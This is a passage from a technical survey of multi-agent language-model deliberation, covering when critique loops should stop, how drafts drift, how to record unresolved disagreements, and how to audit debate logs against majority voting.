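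Some reports lead to a probability for each of several outcomes, such as possible diagnoses. For these, Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, propose stopping when discussion no longer reduces uncertainty. Their system, MACI, averages two agents' probabilities, giving more weight to the agent with better arguments, as rated by judges from other model families. It then calculates:

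information gain = (previous entropy − current entropy) / log(number of outcomes)

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. If four diagnoses start at 25% each and a round narrows them to two at 50% each, entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. Dividing this 1-bit drop by log₂ 4, which is 2, gives a gain of 0.5.

The program also tracks how far apart the two agents' probabilities are. It stops when both information gain and the fall in disagreement have stayed low for two rounds in a row, provided the cited evidence is good enough. The default thresholds are 0.02 for information gain and 0.05 for disagreement.

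On 1,500 diagnosis cases, MACI's leading diagnosis was right 77.8% of the time, and it used 18,400 tokens per case. A debate with a fixed adversarial stance scored 74.1% with 22,600 tokens, and the best single model scored 72.1% with 6,800. MACI used 19% fewer tokens than the other debate, but the stopping rule may not be the reason. The rule needs two consecutive comparisons between rounds, which take at least three rounds. The debates averaged 2.7, so some must have ended for another reason, such as reaching the token budget. In a published case about dengue fever, the debate stopped after disagreement fell steeply in the third round, from 0.37 to 0.02, although Chang and Chang attribute the stop to a plateau.

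The formula also treats any rise in uncertainty as zero gain. If a good objection makes both agents less sure, the program records no progress, and several such rounds could end the debate just as it becomes useful. Agents that confidently share a wrong diagnosis also produce a plateau.

### Approval of an unchanged version

A stricter rule requires every reviewer to approve the same version. Suppose one reviewer approves version 3 and another asks for a change, then approves version 4. Each has approved a draft, but the change may have broken something that the first reviewer checked. A program can enforce the stricter rule by cancelling all approvals whenever the text changes.

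*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) uses a similar rule for code. A main agent writes a version and leaves it unchanged for up to five exchanges, in which a reviewer assesses it and a critic challenges the review. The system accepts the code only if the reviewer and critic agree immediately that it has no flaws. Otherwise, even if they reach agreement by arguing, the main agent edits the code and the new version goes through the whole review again.

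This method solved 87% of 105 programming problems, compared with 77% for a single attempt and 82% for a system in which a fourth agent combined the reviews of three independent reviewers. When Qiu and Gill tested only the reviewing, on 100 real code changes, the pair did worse than a lone reviewer. The pair's F1 score, which measures how well a system finds the same problems as human reviewers without adding spurious ones, was 0.457, compared with 0.495 for the lone reviewer.

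In one of these cases, the reviewer approved a change and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic conceded, and the review no longer mentioned the bug. Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts so that the critic had to either cite contradicting code or label its objection as a concern. The reviewer had to answer a concern by citing code that confirmed or refuted the bug. The F1 score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. But Qiu and Gill designed the fix after studying failures on this benchmark, so it may work less well on other code.

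Unanimous approval can also take a long time. If each of five reviewers independently objects to a flawless draft 20% of the time, all five approve it only 33% of the time. The loop would need about three versions on average, and each unnecessary revision could introduce a mistake. In the extreme case of Shrivastava's experiment, waiting for the critic's approval never ended a loop early. The rule therefore needs a limit on the number of rounds, and it doesn't catch omissions that every reviewer misses.

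### Why no theorem guarantees that drafts settle

Banach's fixed-point theorem does guarantee that some repeated processes settle. It applies to contractions, which bring any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor:

distance between F(x) and F(y) ≤ k × distance between x and y, where k < 1

For example, let F halve a number and add 10. Starting from 0, the first three results are 10, 15 and 17.5. Starting from 100, they are 60, 40 and 30. Both sequences approach 20, the only number that F leaves unchanged.

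In an earlier version of the project, Shrivastava claimed that the loop of writing and criticism was a contraction. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because there is no proof that the contraction factor k is below 1 for a language model, and because a model can return different texts for the same input. The remaining theorem is only that the loop ends, which it does because it is limited to six rounds. In the experiment, distances shrank on average, but they shrank at every step in only about 5% of loops.

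A contraction would not guarantee a good answer. It has only one fixed point, so every first draft, good or bad, would lead to the same final text. Chang and Chang prove that disagreement in their system does not grow and that debates end, but they assume that agents average their probabilities with limited noise, which would need to be tested on real agents.

Small changes between drafts don't prove that a loop has settled. A cosine distance of 0.06 corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees, so five such steps in the same direction would turn the draft's vector by more than 90 degrees. Comparing each draft with the original task, as well as with the previous draft, would help catch this drift.

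#### Paraphrasing and negation

The prompt can determine whether a loop settles. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, had a small model rewrite a sentence about the power of music 50 times, each time starting from its previous output. One prompt asked for slightly more natural wording with exactly the same meaning. The other asked it to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

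| | Paraphrasing | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the original sentence | settled near 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Stable clusters found | yes | none |

Even the paraphrasing loop settled some way from the original. It had five stable clusters at the strictest tolerance, two at the middle one and one at the loosest. Tacheny used a single model and starting sentence, so the results don't establish a general law. But they suggest a risk for critique-and-synthesis loops, in which the writer's instructions are often to preserve the draft and the critic's are to oppose it. If the writer accepts every objection, the loop may behave more like negation than paraphrasing.

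### Drift and collapse

Loops can also make a text worse while appearing to polish it. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) gave four models 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, programming and mathematics, then asked for eleven revisions. Some prompts were vague, such as "Improve it", and others named a goal.

For ideas and code, improvements came early if at all. When prompted for speed, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code that passed its tests 90% of the time on the first turn, but pass rates for the stronger models often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. The code tended to grow longer while changing little in meaning, so an embedding test might have indicated convergence as the programs stopped working. With ideas, Llama 3.1 8B became repetitive. By the twelfth turn, less than 9% of its phrases were new, and under one prompt its answer was more than 16 times as long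 as the first.

The experiment was harsher than most real loops because the models received only their own previous output and were never shown the original task again. Without the test requirements, a model can easily break working code. In mathematics, however, Llama's accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.5% over the twelve turns, mostly under a prompt to explain each step in more detail. The gain is surprisingly large for a small model on very hard problems, and it depends on another model's grading. If the gain is real, a rule that stops after a few rounds without improvement could miss later ones.

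Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied a similar decline in discussions among three agents, which they call problem drift. After each turn, they compared the current answer with a reference answer and calculated:

change in focus = current score − previous score

A discussion drifts if these changes add up to a negative number. The table compares answers after seven turns with those after the first, using Llama 3.1 70B:

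| Task | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.2% | 69.9% |
| News summaries | 37.9% | 54.1% |
| Following instructions | 6.1% | 11.8% |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 4.0% | 8.7% |

Drift was more common on writing tasks than on multiple-choice questions, but many of the losses in writing were small. The writing score measures similarity to a reference text, so a harmless change of wording can lower it. Drift on multiple-choice questions was more serious, because it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

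Agents first reached agreement within two turns in 99% of cases, so most of the later discussion took place after they could have stopped. Most discussions that drifted did not recover. Eight human experts examined 170 drifting discussions and most often found a lack of progress (35%), poor feedback (26%) or a lack of clarity (25%).

Becker and colleagues' measure needs a reference answer, so a working loop can't use it to decide when to stop. They therefore had a judge model compare successive answers and bring in an adviser when it detected drift, which reduced the number of drifting discussions by 31%. A loop can also keep its earlier drafts and compare the last one with the best of them before delivering a result.

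#### Measures that disagree

A program can measure convergence without a reference answer in several ways, but the measures don't always agree. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five models agreed on short thematic labels for online comments. They measured overlap in wording, similarity of embeddings, and intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent directions the labels vary in.

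Overlap in wording generally rose with more rounds, but the prompt made a larger difference. In groups of five, one prompt gave an average overlap of 0.62 after one round and 0.71 after five, while another gave 0.28 and 0.33. Embedding similarity rose only slightly overall, but intrinsic dimension fell clearly in the larger groups, mostly after the first exchange. A threshold that works for one measure or prompt may therefore be useless for another. Intrinsic dimension also describes a large collection of labels, so it can't be used to decide when to end a single discussion.

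Parfenova and colleagues also estimated how confident the agents sounded, by subtracting the number of hedging words such as "might" from the number of words such as "clearly" and dividing by the length of the text. All the models sounded more confident as the rounds went on. The comments had no correct labels, so the study could not test whether the agents also became more accurate. A loop that stops when its agents sound confident could therefore end just because enough rounds have passed.

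### Stopping with a stable disagreement

Delphi researchers distinguish stability, meaning opinions have stopped changing, from consensus, meaning the experts agree. Suppose eight experts split five to three over whether a budget is realistic, and another questionnaire changes neither their views nor their reasons. Another round is unlikely to add much, even though they still disagree. Agreement can also be unstable, as when agents accept a persuasive argument that nobody has yet checked.

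A loop for drafts should stop when the agents' positions stop changing, and it should report separately whether they agree. A loop that can end only in agreement pressures any agent that still disagrees, and Qiu and Gill's critic dropped a correct objection under that kind of pressure. More rounds can't supply missing evidence or settle what the user values.

In practice, the loop could stop after a full round in which:

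- no agent raises a new objection or brings new evidence;
- no agent changes its position on an open issue;
- every open objection has a reply that addresses its reasons.

The program should check each agent's position, not only the vote count, because a five-to-three split stays the same when two agents swap sides. The third condition catches cases where the writer ignores its critic, which a distance test would wrongly count as convergence. The rule can still fail if an agent keeps rewording an old objection so that it looks new, or if agents keep their positions after losing the evidence for them. The rule therefore needs a limit on rounds and a list of issues with their supporting evidence.

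None of these studies tests the whole combination, but some systems use parts of it. MACI stops when disagreement is no longer falling, even if some remains, and lists the information that would help settle the question, such as particular blood tests. *PaperJury* (2026) describes a system for revising scientific papers that keeps a ledger of issues and sends the writer only those it judges both valid and fixable. The ledger's state and fixed limits determine when the loop ends.

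A person can then decide how to handle the remaining disputes. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a manuscript-writing system that flags any conflict between sources that it cannot resolve. The manuscript's owner chooses whether to present both positions, favour one source or remove the claim. The system records the requested changes and rejected claims along with the final version.

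## What a disagreement report records

A person who has to rule on a dispute that the agents left open needs to know more than how they voted. "Two agents recommended approval and one objected" does not tell a reader whether the objector had found an error, read the case differently or cared more about cost. A disagreement report is a structured record, delivered with the result, that has one entry for each dispute. A useful entry has these fields:

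- the disputed claim, in one sentence that an agent could accept or reject;
- each position and the agents that hold it, with their blind answers and any later switch;
- the evidence and reasons for each position, with a source for every fact;
- what the agents tried in order to settle the dispute;
- why that did not work;
- what would settle it, such as a document, a measurement or a ruling by a named person;
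- the decision taken in the meantime, who took it and which assumptions it rests on.

The first field needs the most care because one sentence can contain several claims. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording how an AI system reached a conclusion. One example is the argument that students who take music lessons score higher on maths tests, so schools should fund music to raise maths scores. The procedure splits this into three claims. It provisionally accepts that music students score higher. It defers judgment on whether lessons would raise scores, since family income could explain the gap. It rejects the case for funding as argued. Without the split, two agents could argue for several rounds while one defended the first claim and the other attacked the second.

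### A sample entry (invented)

In the earlier example of a town considering electric buses, a sceptical draft warned that battery replacements could wipe out the savings. An entry for that dispute might look like this, with every name, figure and document made up:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Disputed claim | Each electric bus will recover its extra purchase cost within eight years. |
| Positions | Yes: agents A and B. No, it will take eleven years: agent C. B's blind answer was also eleven years. B switched after reading A's answer and cited no new evidence. |
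| Evidence both sides accept | An electric bus costs $160,000 more than a diesel one and saves $20,000 a year (supplier's quote, page 4). |
| Reasons for yes | A neighbouring town's buses still run on their first batteries after seven years (its transport report, page 12). |
| Reasons for no | The battery warranty ends after six years, and a new battery costs $60,000 (supplier's quote, page 9). |
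| What the agents tried | Two rounds of criticism and a search for battery data from hilly routes. |
| Why the dispute remains | The neighbouring town is flat, this one is not, and the search found nothing. |
| What would settle it | Battery readings from an operator with hilly routes, or an eight-year warranty. |
| Decision meanwhile | The town's transport officer ordered two buses instead of twenty. |
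| Reopen the decision if | The supplier extends the warranty, or either bus loses a fifth of its battery capacity. |
| Open question | What will diesel cost in five years? All three agents assumed today's price. |
| Wording | A wrote the reasons for yes, and C wrote the reasons for no. |

The final vote was two to one for eight years, but the blind answers were two to one for eleven. B gave no new evidence when it switched, so the final majority is weaker support for eight years than it appears. A report with only the final positions would leave out B's switch.

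### Disagreements and open questions

The future price of diesel is an open question, not a disagreement, because no agent has an answer to defend. The agents' shared assumption shouldn't count as agreement on the answer either. Further debate may settle a disagreement, but the agents can't learn the future price by debating.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tracks what each claim in a conversation depends on and keeps questions separate from claims. When someone asks a question, the program adds it to a queue without committing anyone to a claim. In one scripted conversation, three engineers investigating an outage notice that login traffic is three times its normal level. Over the next eight turns, they propose and reject a theory about the login failures, while the traffic remains unexplained. Then one engineer suggests that the website keeps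 retrying expired logins. The rejected theory and the unexplained traffic need different entries because only the theory had evidence against it.

An entry for an open question should also include the missing evidence. Chang and Chang want every deferral to include a description of the evidence that would most reduce the uncertainty. For the music lessons, they suggest assigning lessons at random, studying a lottery for places, or comparing members of the same family.

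The record should also allow for comparisons with no clear winner. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) reports 2,100 comparisons between AI-generated images of public spaces. Evaluators had no preference in 52.4% of them and preferred the image from a specially tuned model in 33.3%. Leaving out the neutral answers would raise the tuned model's share to 70%. A report that makes every agent choose a side could exaggerate a preference in the same way.

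### A different reading or a different weighing

When agents disagree, the next step depends on why. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, classify cases by comparing the agents' decisions with their reasoning. Five copies of one model, each given a different perspective such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, decided whether a platform should keep or remove a post. A program used embeddings to measure how similar their written reasoning was, averaged over all ten pairs, and checked whether enough agents had made the same decision.

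| Reasoning | Decisions | Default action | Posts | Disagreement among people (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | Accept, and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Similar | Agree | Accept | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Disagree | Look for context or hold another round | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Disagree | Send to a person | 76 | 0.782 |

Suppose a post calls "the newcomers" parasites. One agent thinks the newcomers are immigrants, and another thinks they are newly elected politicians. They disagree about what the post means, and the rest of the thread may show which of them is right. Now suppose both agree that the post is about politicians, but one would remove it as abuse and the other would keep it as political criticism. They disagree about which value matters more, so more context is unlikely to help, and a person with authority over the platform's rules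 has to choose.

These actions are defaults. Any post that involves a serious risk or a legal requirement goes to a person, while the system may settle a low-risk dispute itself if human review would cost too much. The scheme is meant for questions of value. When agents reason similarly about a factual question but reach opposite conclusions, it is more likely that one of them has made a mistake, and the right response is to check a source or run a test.

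Wawer and Chudziak tested the scheme on 600 posts that several people had already rated. The raters disagreed considerably more about the posts that divided the agents. But they disagreed about as much for one kind of agent disagreement as for the other (0.751 and 0.782), so the test gives little support for treating the two kinds differently. The raters also disagreed a lot about the 24 posts on which the agents agreed for similar reasons. The default rule decides those posts automatically, although similar reasoning from copies of one model is weak evidence that the agents are right.

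The similarity measure may be part of the problem, because an agent told to think about the law and one told to think about free speech will use different words even if they understand a post in the same way. The program could then misclassify a conflict of values as a difference in interpretation. A designer could have each agent state its interpretation of the post before arguing for a decision, and compare only those statements.

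### Formats for keeping a dispute on record

#### Records that nobody can overwrite

The TRACE format is write-once. A program can add a new version of a record but can't change or delete an old one. Chang and Chang illustrate this with a made-up flood rescue. A forecast gives a boat's route a success score of 0.92, but current conditions are unlike those the forecasting model was built for. The system therefore defers the decision in a first record, which lists a current view of the channel as missing and includes a suggestion to fly a drone. The drone finds debris, and the system rejects the route in a second record. Because the first record survives, an auditor can see that the system held the boat back before anyone knew about the debris.

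The format also separates the verdict on a claim from the action that follows. Two users can read the same verdict and act differently because one has more to lose. The basic record has 33 fields, including the missing evidence and a suggested repair, but no separate field for who holds each position, which a disagreement report would need to add. Chang and Chang present the format without a performance test and acknowledge that a writer could fill every field with invented evidence and still pass the automatic checks.

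#### The arguments behind a stance

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, keep a ledger of arguments for each agent in a simulated debate. Each record contains a claim, its direction (for or against), its strength from 0 to 1, where it came from and whether it is active. If two similar claims point the same way, the program keeps the stronger one active and archives the other. It then calculates the agent's stance from the active records. When every argument gets full weight, the formula is:

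L = sum of ln(1 + strength) for arguments in favour − the same sum for arguments against

stance = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

The stance runs from −1 (opposed) to +1 (in favour). Suppose one agent has a single argument in favour, with strength 0.5, and another has an argument in favour with strength 0.8 and one against with strength 0.2. L is ln 1.5 for both agents, so both have a stance of 0.2. A report that listed only stances would show the agents in full agreement and omit the second agent's argument against.

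A program calculates each change of stance from the arguments listed in the ledger, so the ledger explains the change more reliably than an agent's own account, which the agent may write after its answer is already fixed. But the program also tells the language model which stance to express, so the ledger doesn't show how an ordinary agent changes its mind. The method had a similar limit when it was replayed on 2,495 records of people's opinions during discussions. It worked best for people who moved in the direction of the evidence they had received. Many others kept their opinion or changed it for reasons that the extracted arguments did not capture.

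#### Accepting a decision without withdrawing the objection

In a second scripted conversation from He and colleagues, a team chooses software that lets several people edit a document at once. Alice, the product lead, picks a library called Yjs. Bob, an engineer, prefers another library, ShareDB, and warns that Yjs keeps a history that could grow to 10 to 50 times the size of the document, and that switching later would take six months. Bob accepts that the decision is Alice's but doesn't withdraw his objection.

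The record contains Alice's decision, Bob's dissent and three assumptions behind the decision: that documents are short, that people edit them in brief bursts, and that the company has not confirmed a plan for long-running documents. If the company confirms the plan, the program follows the links from that assumption and flags the decision for review. The program does not reopen the idea of writing the software from scratch, which the team dropped because of a six-week deadline that hasn't changed.

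Of the formats compared here, this one deals most fully with dissent after a decision, but it lets a decision-maker choose an option only if the record contains no direct objection to it. Bob's storage objections are filed under an earlier, abandoned plan that used Yjs without a central server, although they apply equally to the version Alice chose. Filing them under her version would have blocked her decision. Someone who looks up that version will find Bob's general dissent but not his figures, unless they also check the abandoned plan.

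The filing depends on a language model that labels each remark, for example as a question or an objection. He and colleagues tried four models on this conversation, and the best labelled 65% of the remarks exactly right. Newer models may do better, but the person who raised an objection should still check where it was filed.

#### Closing an objection

A record also needs a rule for when an objection is closed. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, had six agents with different specialities review six technical proposals. Under their protocol, an objection counts only if it names a concrete, checkable defect. It stays open until the objector withdraws it or acknowledges a written rebuttal. The system logs every assessment, the steps in between and the final decision.

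The group accepted none of the six proposals when any agent could veto one. A program that averaged the agents' scores accepted all six, because high scores outweighed every objection. The new protocol, which also includes other filters, accepted two, then three after the agents adjusted its settings. These results come from a single run, which did not establish which proposals deserved acceptance.

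Requiring a checkable defect excludes vague complaints, but it also excludes disputes over values, which have no defect to check. Requiring the objector's consent offers little protection if the objector concedes too easily, as Qiu and Gill's critic did over a real bug. The log should therefore keep the objection, the rebuttal and the concession, so that an auditor can judge whether the rebuttal answered the objection.

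#### Settled and contested provisions

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, make room for lasting disputes over values. Their subject is the written principles that developers use to train a model, and they propose giving every provision one of three labels:

- Settled: nobody has a material objection to the wording.
- Contested: the document contains a main wording and at least one minority wording of equal standing. For each, it says who proposed it, on what grounds and at what stage.
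- Underdetermined: the drafters deliberately leave the matter open, for instance because the laws of two countries conflict.

A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, is shared by a group rather than held only by individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. Later reviews can change the label. Keeping minority wordings lets an auditor notice if the same group loses in every revision.

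The second condition does not directly apply to agents, because they represent nobody unless a designer gives them that role. A designer could instead give the same role and documents to a different model. If the same objection appears again, it probably comes from the case or the role rather than from the first model's tendencies.

### When to write an entry

If the agents give scores, a program can open an entry whenever the scores are far apart. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a system in which several judges with different personas score the same transcript of an AI agent under test. The system checks whether the judges disagree, has them vote again if necessary, and links its findings to specific turns in the transcript.

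A simple version of such a check sets a limit on the spread, the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If four judges give 9, 8, 8 and 3 out of 10, the average is 7 but the spread is 6, so a limit of 3 would trigger an entry. The right limit depends on the number of judges, because a larger group is more likely to include an extreme score by chance. If scores vary around the same value with a standard deviation of 1, the average spread is about 1.7 for three judges and 3.1 for ten. A limit of 3 would therefore trigger entries much more often with ten judges than with three.

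The program should write the entry before any second vote. If the judges read one another's reasons first, the one who gave a 3 may give in to the others, and an entry based on the new scores would miss the dispute.

Some disputes never appear in the scores. A program should also open an entry when:

- the loop stops while an objection is still open;
- the agents start out divided and end up unanimous;
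- an agent drops an objection without receiving a reply to its reasons;
- the synthesis omits a contradiction between the drafts.

The second trigger is easy to overlook because the agents no longer disagree, but a 3–0 vote that began as 2–1 is weaker evidence than one that was unanimous from the start.

### The case against recording everything

These triggers can produce more entries than anyone will read. In the earlier example, one critic raised about ten false objections to a nearly finished draft, so three such critics could raise up to thirty. Someone who has to read them all may well miss a valid objection. Sending every dispute to a person is also impractical. Wawer and Chudziak's agents disagreed on 458 of the 600 posts. The share may be lower in everyday moderation, because the researchers had selected posts to cover different levels of human disagreement.

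A designer can keep a complete log for auditors and give the reader a short report of only the disputes whose outcome could change the decision. The report would include the battery dispute, because its outcome affects how many buses the town should order, but not a dispute over whether each bus saves $20,000 or $20,100 a year. Merging similar objections, as Belief Engine does with similar arguments, would shorten the report further, but the merged entry should still name every agent that raised the point independently.

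Recording a dispute can also become a way to avoid a decision. Beltoft and colleagues anticipate this and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to mark a provision as contested. The interim decision field in a disagreement report serves a similar purpose, because whoever fills it in has to say what will happen while the dispute remains open.

#### Dissent on instruction

Some recorded disagreement exists only because agents were prompted to produce it. *Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) describes Meta Council, a system in which every agent must supply dissenting points and the final document has a section for dissenting views. These requirements prevent the synthesiser from quietly dropping minority views, but they also mean that a reader can't infer from the section alone that any agent actually favoured a different decision.

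The dissent requirement does not guarantee different opinions either. Liu found that agents running on the smallest of five models did not produce diverse views, even with detailed expert personas. On questions with a fixed set of answers, the full synthesis was right 75% of the time, a majority vote 80% and the single best agent 50%. These figures compare whole methods, so they do not show whether the required dissent helped.

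Disagreement prompted by tone is just as hard to interpret, because Qian's agents voiced far more of it under hostile instructions but mostly kept their choices. An entry should therefore include any instruction to object and whether the agent would choose differently if the decision were its own. Agents also need to be able to report no objection. Blind answers are a further check if the agents give them before receiving the instruction. If all the agents chose the same option then, a later objection may still be correct, but it should count as a test of the answer, not as a minority opinion.

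#### Who describes the losing side

The synthesiser usually writes the report, and it may give a weak or inaccurate account of a position it has just rejected. For example, it could reduce agent C's case to "concerns about battery life", leaving out the six-year warranty and the $60,000 replacement. Language-model summaries of public opinion tend to under-represent minority positions.

Beltoft and colleagues argue that the body that drafts the main text should also draft the minority versions. Otherwise, the minority text will be worse written, and an argument the document claims to preserve can be lost. They give reasons for this rule but don't test it. Their reasoning is also less persuasive for agents, because copies of one model write about equally well. The greater risk with agents is that the synthesiser leaves out the strongest point against its own conclusion.

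The dissenting agent could write its own entry instead of the synthesiser, which takes one extra model call. Asking it to approve the synthesiser's version also takes a call, but many agents agree so readily that their approval means little. The closest test with people is the Habermas Machine, whose revised statements incorporated minority criticism. That supports letting dissenters respond, although people may defend their views more firmly than agents do.

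The best-tested remedy is to require agents to cite code for each objection or label it as a concern. Qiu and Gill's code reviews improved under this rule, although it still needs to be tested on new code. A similar rule for disagreement reports would require each side to give a source or a calculation, or to say that the dispute is about values.

Chang and Chang's format marks whether a part of an argument was in the original text, came from its author in answer to a question, or was reconstructed by the evaluator. With these labels, readers of a disagreement report would know when the synthesiser had supplied the losing side's reasoning. The log can also keep the dissenting agent's original wording next to the edited entry, so an auditor can check what the synthesiser changed.

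## Judging a deliberation from its record

An auditor can also use the log to judge the loop itself, by checking which answers it changed across many questions. Final accuracy alone is a poor guide. Suppose a vote on three agents' blind answers is right on 80 of 100 questions, and two loops that start from those answers both finish with 80 right. One loop left every majority answer as it was, so its discussion wasted computation. The other corrected 10 majority answers and made 10 others wrong, so it could gain up to ten points if it could filter out the bad changes. Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents were close to the second case, since their discussion made as many majority answers wrong as it corrected.

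Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that debate can lower accuracy over time, even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. The agents often switched from right answers to wrong ones in response to their peers' reasoning. A final score would show the drop in accuracy but not how it happened. A full log contains the answer each agent gave before seeing the others' answers, each later switch, and the messages the agent had read just before it.

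### A minimal set of measures

Seven measures cover most of what a designer needs to know about a loop that answers questions:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Needs known answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over voting | Final accuracy minus the accuracy of a vote that uses the same amount of computation | Yes |
| Corrections and new errors | Questions on which the majority went from wrong to right, and from right to wrong | Yes |
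| Minorities recovered | Share of right minority answers that the loop adopts, next to the share of right majority answers it abandons | Yes |
| Wrong unanimity | Share of unanimous final answers that are wrong | Yes |
| Vanished disputes | Share of questions with split blind answers on which the result mentions no disagreement | No |
| Unexplained switches | Share of changed answers that follow no new evidence, calculation or specific objection | No |
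| Unanswered objections | Share of objections that the loop closes without a reply to their reasons | No |

The first four measures require a test set. A designer can track the last three in everyday use, but they measure how well the loop handles disputes, not whether its answers are right; an unexplained switch, for example, may still be a correction. For loops that write reports, fact retention belongs on the list too.

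Both halves of the third measure must appear together, because a system that always sided with the minority would recover every correct minority answer and still be useless. Two recent systems are designed to do better than that by using the record.

### Checking the points where arguments part

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe AgentAuditor, which replaces the final vote in a debate. It works as follows:

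1. A program cuts each agent's written reasoning into short steps, such as one calculation or one factual claim.
2. It compares the steps using embeddings and arranges them in a tree. Agents whose steps mean roughly the same thing share a path, and a step that differs starts a new branch.
3. Wherever the tree branches, an auditor model receives the shared steps before the split and the next few steps on each branch.
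4. The auditor picks the more reliable branch. It checks the arithmetic, the logic, the conditions in the question and any assumptions, and it favours concise reasoning.
5. The system follows that branch to the next split, and so on until it reaches an answer. It can keep a second branch open in case an early choice was wrong.

In one example, most agents got a word problem about pizzas wrong. One branch mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes. Another counted a person named Kate with no basis in the problem. Such errors are easy to miss in a fluent solution, but easy to notice when that solution is compared with a branch that doesn't make them.

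The auditor's input also includes how many agents support each branch, so it could learn to favor the majority. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues trained it on pairs of right and wrong branches, balanced so that the number of supporters did not predict which branch was right.

They report results separately for questions on which the majority was right and questions on which only a minority was. AMC is a set of competition mathematics problems:

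| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.28% | 65.35% | 91.67% | 81.82% |
| A model judges the full answers | 89.60% | 6.70% | 83.33% | 72.73% |
| A model solves the problem again | 76.87% | 34.65% | 75.00% | 3.64% |

The vote scores 0% by definition when the majority is wrong, so the comparison with 65.35% is little evidence of the overall benefit, which depends on how often the minority is right. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor recovers about 65 of every 100 correct minority answers and loses about three of every 100 correct majority answers. It beats the vote if the minority is right at least once for every 24 times the majority is right. On AMC, the minority must be right once for every ten times. For the model that judged full answers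 on GSM8K, the minority would have to be right about three times for every two times the majority is right, which is unlikely in practice.

Across four debate systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor was on average about 3.2 points more accurate than a vote. It used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the judge, because it reads only the passages around each split. The agents were small models, and the advantage shrank as they improved. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter model, where a vote was already right on 92% to 94% of GSM8K questions, AgentAuditor added less than a point. On AMC, AgentAuditor's 81.82% and the judge's 72.73% match nine and eight right answers out of eleven, so the difference may be a single question.

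If every agent makes the same mistake, the tree has no branch at that point and the auditor has nothing to compare. Discussion makes this more likely because agents borrow each other's reasoning. An auditor could therefore learn more from a tree built from the answers agents gave before seeing each other's than from one built after the last round. Yang and colleagues also warn that a structured audit can look more reliable than a simple vote and lead users to trust its result too much.

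### Learning when to overturn a vote

AgentAuditor examines what the agents argued, whereas *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on how they behaved. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each independently answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, then debated for two rounds. In each round, they had to state whether they had changed their position and why. The final vote was two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those, about one in four.

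For each split vote, a program extracts 22 features from the log. Ten describe the debate, including whether the minority held its position throughout, how often each side introduced new arguments, and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which is given the transcript but not the right answer and rates, for example, the quality of each side's reasoning. A statistical model built from decision trees then estimates the probability that the minority is right, and the system overturns the vote if that probability exceeds a threshold.

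| Method | Votes rightly overturned | Votes wrongly overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the log and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

Minority Sentinel raised accuracy from 74.3% to about 76.0%, although nearly one in five of its interventions was a mistake and it left 136 minorities with the right answer outvoted. GPT-4o recovered more right answers but overturned so many correct majorities that keeping the vote would have been better.

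Even the gain of 1.7 points is probably too high, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they scored. A single threshold for all six benchmarks gave a gain of 1.1 points, but they also chose that one after seeing the results. They did not compare the system with a vote on the blind answers, which might have recovered part of the 39 if the debate led some agents to abandon right answers.

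The ten features of the debate accounted for most of the system's performance, producing 31 right and nine wrong reversals on their own. But the same behaviour can have different causes. In six of the full system's nine mistakes, the minority was GPT-4o-mini, whose role prompt included an instruction to resist conformity. Its persistence is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor can know this only by reading the prompt.

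On GSM8K, Minority Sentinel recovered the correct answer in 11 of the 16 cases where the minority was right, and it wrongly overturned no votes. AgentAuditor recovered a similar share, two thirds, on the same benchmark with different agents. On commonsense questions, Minority Sentinel recovered only three of 54 and wrongly overturned two votes. A reader can check the record for arithmetic errors, but when two answers are both plausible, the record may contain little that helps the reader choose between them.

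### How much dissent to expect

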